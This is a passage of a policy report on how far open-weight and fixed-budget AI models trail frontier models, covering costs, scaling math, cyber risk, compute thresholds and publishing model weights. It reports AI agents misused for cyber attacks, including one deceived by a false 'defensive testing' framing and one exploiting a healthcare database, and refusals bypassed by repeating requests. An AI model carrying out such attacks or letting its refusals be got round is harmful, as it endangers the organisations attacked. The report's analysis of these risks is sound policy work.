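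The most likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more to public tests. Test questions and answers can leak into the training text, or a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. Closed developers do this too, but they may depend on it less because they have more paying customers and see more varied work.

In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on an unpublished test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

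Other explanations probably account for part of the difference:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers the score. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results.
- The tests cover different skills. In the 17-test analysis, every test in the reasoning category was private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like an effect of secrecy.
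- Some private tests were not equally private for everyone. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, which could have raised closed models' scores.

The last two could exaggerate the lag measured on private tests. Even so, eight to ten months is a better estimate than four to six months of how far open models trail the best ones on unfamiliar work, because users' own tasks are not in any public test.

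| Measurement | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | 3.5 (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 17-test analysis, 2026 | general, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| 17-test analysis, 2026 | general, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 |
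| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | software and research tasks | 4.8 and 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 |

AISI found that the lag was shrinking, as did Cloutier and colleagues. But in the 17-test analysis, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

### Models that run on one graphics card

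Anyone can download the largest open models, but few people own a machine that can run them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. Most people therefore pay a company to run such a model for them, or choose a smaller one.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It counted models with up to 40 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 20 gigabytes, which leaves some of the card's memory for the calculations. On GPQA-Diamond, the best of these models was LG's EXAONE 4.0, which scored 74% in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 had passed that level. The same calculation for the other three measures in Epoch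 AI's data gives lags of six to eight months. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9. It came out in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3 exceeded that score. If the version that runs on a home computer performs as well as the hosted one, the lag was still under a year. This estimate is rough because the score is uncertain by several points in each direction.

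Frontier capabilities may take longer to reach a single consumer graphics card. Ahmad Osman, who works on running AI models locally, predicted in a 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. That would be around the end of 2027, two years after GPT-5.2 first reached a similar level.

### What it costs to use a model

Someone who can't run a large model at home pays for each token the model reads or writes. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

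The price per token can mislead, however, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a token costs a tenth as much but the model uses five times as many, the task is only twice as cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what each model would charge to complete a whole test. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, looking only at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

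| Test | Fall in price per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result comes from only 13 data points, and its range includes zero decline. The rates also apply only to buyers who always pick the best value. Across all models, prices fell by factors of 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

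The price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. The price of a new result is therefore likely to fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

Competition explains some of the fall, since a company may cut its profit margin without making the model any cheaper to run. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host and offer at a lower price than its rivals. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms lowered prices about 3-fold a year. They treated a 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, which slightly overstates the effect of hardware. Dividing 4.6 by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5.

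Over the same period, running the best model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, depending on the test. Both trends are possible because the best models do much more computing per question. If the price of computing fell tenfold but a slightly higher score took 100 times as much computing, the new record would cost ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending, and the best score available at a low fixed price had almost stopped rising. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests.

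Open models often match the earlier performance of closed models at a lower price. AISI compared prices for pairs of closed and open models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value on GPQA-Diamond across most low and mid-range prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

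### Models that developers keep to themselves

Almost every lag above starts on the day a closed model was released, but its developer had the model before then. The full delay is

time from first existence to download = time held back + measured lag

Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of how long companies hold models back before release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so DeepSeek-V2 matched it about 14 months after its release and 21 months after OpenAI finished training it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable, which they treat as its public version. Adding 114 days to Epoch AI's average lag of four months gives almost eight months.

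Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its chart doesn't include those models, so the real lag can grow even while the measured lag shrinks.

The published figures are therefore minimum estimates of how far open models trail the best existing model, but only if the test scores are accurate. A badly configured server can make an open model look further behind than it is.

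## Whether a fixed budget catches up with the frontier

According to the lag formula, a student with a fixed budget falls about six months further behind the frontier every year, because the leading developers keep spending more. The gap in ability can still shrink if each year of frontier progress adds less than the one before.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that "meek" models, which are trained on a small budget that never grows, will catch up with the frontier.

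### Why the gap in loss shrinks

The argument starts from a scaling law for the lowest loss a model can reach with C FLOP of training:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can reduce its loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computation removes 30% of the loss above that, so a developer whose model is already close to 1.7 gains little from the next increase.

Suppose a student and a large company both start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP in this example and leaves an avoidable loss of 0.85. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. Both developers benefit, so the student's effective computation (operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) grows 3.92-fold a year. The company also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective computation grows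 14-fold. After t years,

gap in loss = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Student's avoidable loss | Company's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap between the company's model and the student's peaks after ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years, when the company's model gives the correct next token about 22% more probability on average. By year 20 the difference is about 1%.

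The company could not keep up this growth in spending for 20 years, since its last training run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. But when Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth after five years, the gap in loss hardly changed.

Time is counted from the last year in which the student's budget was enough to train the best model in the world. For $1,000 they estimate that year was 2017, so the student's disadvantage would have peaked about three years later, around 2020. The date depends heavily on the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older law, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

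Their data give only partial support. On MMLU-Pro, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best models, but those prices are for running a model, not training one. As a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, they looked at models of similar size, whose gap to the best models seemed to be constant or growing.

### Which scores converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. All three people who wrote the earlier paper also co-wrote this one, which sets out when their earlier argument holds.

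A developer with a fixed budget always catches up with the frontier on a bounded score, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. More computation moves both that developer and those at the frontier towards the same ceiling, so the gap between their scores must eventually disappear.

An unbounded score, which can keep rising forever, converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. Writing the score as P(C), the condition is

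P(C) ÷ ln(ln C) → 0 as C grows without limit

Few useful scores grow that slowly. Raising C a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, moves ln(ln C) only from 3.83 to 4.09.

The student and the company show why the double logarithm is the boundary. C grows exponentially for both, so ln C rises in a straight line, by 1.37 a year for the student and 2.64 for the company. The difference between the lines keeps growing, but their ratio levels off at 1.93. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap between the two developers in ln(ln C) levels off at ln 1.93 = 0.66.

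The gap in any score is then roughly that fixed distance multiplied by how steeply the score rises along the ruler. The gap therefore shrinks to zero if the slope does, stays constant if the slope is constant, and grows if the slope keeps increasing. The proof shows that the slope falls to zero exactly when the growth condition holds, under the extra assumption that the slope eventually stops alternating between rising and falling.

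The Epoch Capabilities Index does not meet the condition, because Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. A fixed budget should therefore fall behind by the same number of points on that index every year. But the index is built from test scores that stop at 100%, and the student should catch up on each of those tests.

### Two engineers

Two models can be almost equally accurate on a single step and still differ greatly in how long a task they are likely to finish. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task, and model A gets 99% of steps right while model B gets 99.9%. A then has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and B has an even chance of finishing one of 693.

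Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. The first has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. The success rate that matters to the first engineer can't rise above 100%, but the task length that matters to the second has no upper limit.

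They illustrate the difference with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Their frontier horizon doubles every seven months and passes one hour in early 2025. The fixed-budget model starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and follows the same path at 55% of the speed, which comes from growth rates similar to those above. The figures below follow from their formulas, with four-hour tasks for the first engineer:

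| Years after March 2023 | Frontier, success on four-hour tasks | Fixed budget, same tasks | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 87% | 41% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |
| 15 | 100% | 99.5% | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours |

After 15 years, the first engineer can hardly tell the models apart, but for the second, the frontier model handles tasks about 3,000 times as long as the fixed-budget model does.

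Fogelson and colleagues call their curves stylised estimates, not forecasts. The numbers in the last row are too large to take literally, but the timing of the earlier rows is more useful. The first engineer's gap is widest in late 2027, at 47 percentage points, and doesn't drop below 10 points until late 2032. Even on a score that is certain to converge, someone with a fixed budget can be far behind the frontier for a decade.

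Frontier horizons have also grown faster than in this example. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that they double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The seven-month trend would give about eight hours for November 2026. If the fixed-budget model still improved at 55% of the frontier's rate, the ratio between the two horizons would double every eight months instead of every fifteen or sixteen.

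Which measure to use depends on what people want the model for. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program is no more useful for beating human players, though it still helps in a tournament against other programs. When only the winner gets paid, as with a contract that goes to the best model, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. The convergence results don't cover such contests, because the reward depends on other competitors' ability as well as one's own.

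### Whether the student gets the better algorithms

Both papers assume that every developer gets the same algorithmic gains. A student may get less, partly because some gains depend on the scale of the training run. The best-supported estimate for small runs is a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, well below the 2.8-fold that Gundlach and colleagues use.

Developers also keep some methods secret. Mertens and colleagues found that differences between companies explained 14% to 34% of the variation in models' scores, depending on the sample, compared with 3% to 10% for progress shared by everyone. They estimate that DeepSeek uses computation 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and that Microsoft uses it 60 times as efficiently. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes his company trains more efficiently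 than its rivals, though he has no access to their figures.

Putting other growth rates into the formula for the gap in loss shows how much this matters:

| Assumption | Largest gap | Years to reach it | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' rates | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Frontier spending only doubles each year | 0.13 | 3.8 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
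| Student's algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year | 0.35 | 4.2 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Student gets better hardware but no better algorithms | 0.55 | 5.8 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The gap eventually closes in every row, because cheaper hardware alone keeps lowering the student's loss. Fogelson and colleagues likewise note that the long-run result holds under secrecy as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. But in the last row, the gap after 20 years is wider than it ever gets in the original calculation. In the table, access to algorithms affects the student far more than growth in frontier spending does.

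Matching a frontier model's loss would not guarantee matching its ability, because that loss does not reflect the model's later gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's published loss figures show how large those gains can be. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

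Open-weight models show the same pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their capability scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% range 35% to 75%). Gundlach and colleagues doubted whether their own argument would apply to reinforcement learning, because it can teach a model skills that are not in human text. If a student's model catches up with a frontier model in loss, that is therefore weak evidence that it will become as useful.

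### How fast frontier computation really grows

The 3.57-fold growth in spending comes from a study of training runs between 2010 and 2022, when computation grew fivefold a year. More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the largest runs may explain less of current progress. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training computation have usually been too high.

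backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by McCandlish. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $187 million. If prices fall 2.5-fold a year, a student with $336 would have to wait 14.4 years to afford this. The wait for a hypothetical $800 million run was 16 years, so a frontier model that costs less than a quarter as much shortens the wait by only about a year and a half.

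Kaplan's statement matters more for explaining why the gap exists. If money explains most of the frontier's lead, cheaper hardware and published methods will steadily reduce it, as Gundlach and colleagues describe, but if algorithms explain most of it, the outcome depends on whether those algorithms spread. If frontier spending only doubles each year, the student's lag grows by four months a year when all algorithmic progress is shared and by ten months a year when all of it is secret.

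Kaplan's account seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computation. They may disagree partly because the Mertens data end in March 2025. The Mertens result also depends on estimates of how much computation was used to train closed models. In their data, the computation behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and the last of those models was GPT-4.5, whose training computation OpenAI has not published. If outsiders overestimated it, as Kaplan says they did for Claude, the study overstates the contribution of computation and understates that of algorithms. Kaplan's evidence covers only one company, and he still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding a better algorithm takes many experiments.

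### AI that speeds up its developers' research

Secret algorithms would matter more if AI systems helped the leading developers find them faster. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

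According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the test scores, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

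A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90%, to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic sped up in late 2025, each company doing so once and by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning could then explain Anthropic's acceleration without AI-assisted research. The lower estimate of 1.4 times fits this account, since a company that is catching up with a rival's pace adds less to that of the whole field.

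Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed much of Gemini's recent progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The October report relied on measurements, so it is the better evidence for the period it covers, but the situation may have changed since.

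If METR is right, the effect on the student depends on who else gets the improvements. Suppose the frontier's effective computation used to grow 14-fold a year and that its logarithm now rises twice as fast, entirely because of better algorithms. The time a student must wait for the newest frontier model then changes as follows:

| Pace of frontier progress | Who gets the extra gains | Wait grows each year by |
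|---|---|---|
| Old pace | no extra gains | 0.9 years |
| Doubled | only the frontier developer | 2.9 years |
| Doubled | everyone | 0.3 years |

If everyone gets the extra gains, the student's existing wait also falls by about two-thirds, because the student's own costs start falling faster.

If the speed-up were secret, the reproduction lag would not reveal it for a long time. A student who can now afford to reproduce the frontier results of 2018 is still working through models made before the speed-up, and would keep reaching them at the same rate. The gap in ability would widen immediately, but the lag in years would keep growing at its old pace.

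Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which suggests that the company expects secrecy to matter. But outsiders can use AI to do research too, as shown by the improvements that agents found in the nanochat contest.

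## What the lag means for the spread of useful and dangerous capabilities

Falling costs help the largest developers as well as students. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training a network to label 93% of ImageNet photographs correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders can keep surpassing previous results.

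Suppose a new ability takes a $10 million training run, and the cost of repeating any result falls 2.5-fold a year. A firm with $1 million can train a model with that ability after 2.5 years, and a student with $336 after about 11. But after those 2.5 years, the original developer can spend $10 million on a model that would have cost $100 million at the start.

Wider access and better performance bring different risks. As access widens, more people can do harm with a capability, deliberately or by accident, and the growing number of developers makes it harder for them to agree on precautions. Better performance produces capabilities that nobody has dealt with before. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers that spend the most to encounter these first, and warn that testing may miss some until the model is in wide use.

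The performance effect can protect people too, because a leading developer can use its best model to repair software before attackers exploit the flaws with weaker models. This may not work in every field. Pilz and colleagues think biology may favour attackers, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. The leader's advantage also fades on tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading digits.

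### The lag as time to prepare

If a dangerous ability first appears in a few companies' models, everyone else has some time before it becomes routine. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this time an adaptation buffer in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants governments to use it to build defences. They could help the operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security and plan for recovery after a major attack. They could also defend against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and paying for vaccines that work against many viruses.

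Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious people permanently by tracking advanced chips and guarding the best models' parameters. She compares the problem to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

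Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by recognising a dangerous ability earlier. Toner supports both approaches, including the use of trials that measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. She took such trials to show that the period for preparing for that ability had already begun.

How long defenders have depends on how an attacker would get the ability:

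| Attacker's route | Wait after a closed model's release |
|---|---|
| Train an equivalent from scratch for $336 | about 9 to 18 years, in the case of GPT-4 |
| Download an open-weight equivalent | about 4 to 10 months |
| Misuse the closed model itself | none |

If a developer publishes a model's parameters, an attacker with little money has to wait months rather than many years for the model's capabilities. Any time the developer spends testing the model before release adds to that wait.

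Attackers have already misused closed models directly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by falsely describing the work to it as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and broke into a few of the targets.

### Cyber attacks in 2026

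In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early use of Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. It was keeping the model from the public because safeguards were not strong enough. After the first weeks, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser.

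Repairs to open-source software, which often depend on volunteers, went more slowly. These were the figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Examined by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some unchecked at their request | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day limit, and fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. But some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Finding flaws had become easy, so the number defenders could fix during their head start depended on how many people were available to check and repair them.

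Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up with the best closed ones at finding security flaws.

By July they were still well behind at the harder job of turning a flaw into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot had announced on 16 July and planned to publish by the end of the month. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main results:

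| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component that the model used to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that company | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less useful for attacks. Even with one success in ten, people outside the leading companies could soon run a complete attack on a weakly defended network.

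For months, the predicted wave of attacks did not appear. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but with no comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, a blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

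These statements may be about different things. The earlier ones compared attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the attacks in the NCSC's post used well-known weaknesses. News coverage of the post gives no count of incidents, so it doesn't show how large the rise was.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers combined ready-made attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Security testers originally developed this kind of software to probe their clients' defences. It guides the model through an attack, manages its memory and determines when a person needs to step in.

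Johnson reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that hand more and more decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst there, told a conference in November that older open models with easily bypassed safeguards worked well enough for many attackers. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker only named the target and asked an agent for a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

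*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's judgment that AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough but gave attackers no new ability. The tools were also noisy, which made them easier to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The preparation argument therefore fits these events only partly. The attackers didn't need to wait for open models to match Mythos Preview, because better software had made older models useful enough. Toner had said the buffer could fail this way, and a lag calculated from the models' test scores would not show it. The victims also had time to protect themselves, since the weaknesses were old and most had known fixes, so extra months would have helped only if they had used them.

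Defenders also find it harder to use AI. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds, while a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer. A bad repair can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action. People are in short supply too. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms no longer have the capacity for new work, though others dispute that the industry is struggling.

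KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two frontier models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack by 1 December, although it contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open models follow six to seven months later, the lag Epoch AI measured for cyber skills in October, defenders have until about mid-2027 to prepare for open models that can do the same.

### Rules based on training computation

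Some laws require developers to take extra precautions based on how much computation they used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

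At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model as capable as one at the line needs about a ninth as much two years later, and the presumption no longer covers it. The costs below also assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year:

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same ability | Cost |
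|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $19 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $81,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | $5,300 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | $350 |

A threefold fall each year is close to the average that Ho and colleagues estimated across language models in 2024. At the 1.6-fold annual rate found in small training runs, training the model would still take about two-fifths of the original computation after two years.

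Capable models are already being trained with less than the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, from 2023, as the first model whose training passed that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet it scores about 22 points higher than the first version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability scale.

Specialised tools may never need anything close to frontier-scale compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, an amount of compute that would now cost about $190. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

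Moving the line creates other problems. If lawmakers raise it to keep up with the largest training runs, they exempt models with the abilities that first worried them. A high line can even exempt some frontier models. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, more than it took to train some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026. If lawmakers lower the line to keep covering a given ability, it applies to more developers every year and, on the figures above, reaches the student after eight years. Fogelson and colleagues note that once abilities have spread widely, regulators need either compliance from many people or controls built into the hardware, which would take new technology and a lot of political will.

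Supporters of thresholds can reply that thresholds are meant to catch new abilities, not old ones. Toner similarly distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Export controls on chips, for example, can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. The few developers who can afford the largest runs are likely to discover new dangers first.

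Computation is also convenient to regulate. A developer can calculate how much a training run will use before it begins, when there is no model to test. A few cloud companies own much of the world's AI computing, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies could check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. Limiting someone's access to computing also limits how many copies of a model they can run.

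Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many people use it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. With this flexibility, the threshold is a reasonable first filter for new models, but it gives little protection against an ability that has already become cheap to reproduce.

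### Whether developers should publish parameters

A developer can't take back a model's parameters once people have copied them. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and strengthen safeguards. AISI points out that publishing the parameters permanently ends these options, and that users can often train away a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. The attacks of autumn 2026 are the best evidence of this danger, because many of the attackers used models that anyone can download.

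Withholding a model's parameters delays people with little money the most. A student would wait about 11 years before training an equivalent of Kimi K2.5, but a group with $1 million would wait only 2.6 years. A government could immediately pay the full price of about $11 million or try to steal the parameters. Pilz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers give the parameters only to researchers they have vetted.

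Restrictions on publishing models would have prevented only some of the 2026 attacks. Some attackers had bought access to closed models, and the older open models can't be recalled. The companies behind the leading open models of 2026, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese, so American or European restrictions would not apply to them in China. Earlier attempts to hold a model back have also been short-lived. Two master's students, for example, published their copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version.

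The best evidence for openness comes from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller states keep open-weight models as a hedge, especially since two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

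Openness also matters to people who can't afford the best closed models. At advertised prices, processing 100 million tokens in one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker on that test. But where it is good enough, a university or clinic in a poor country could process about 70 times as many tokens as with Claude for the same money. If the institution had the hardware, it could also adapt the model to local needs and keep its data on its own machines.

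Researchers benefit from published parameters because some experiments require them. AISI says its work on model transparency includes such experiments. Published parameters also let people run new tests on old models, which is how GPT-2 got its CORE score.

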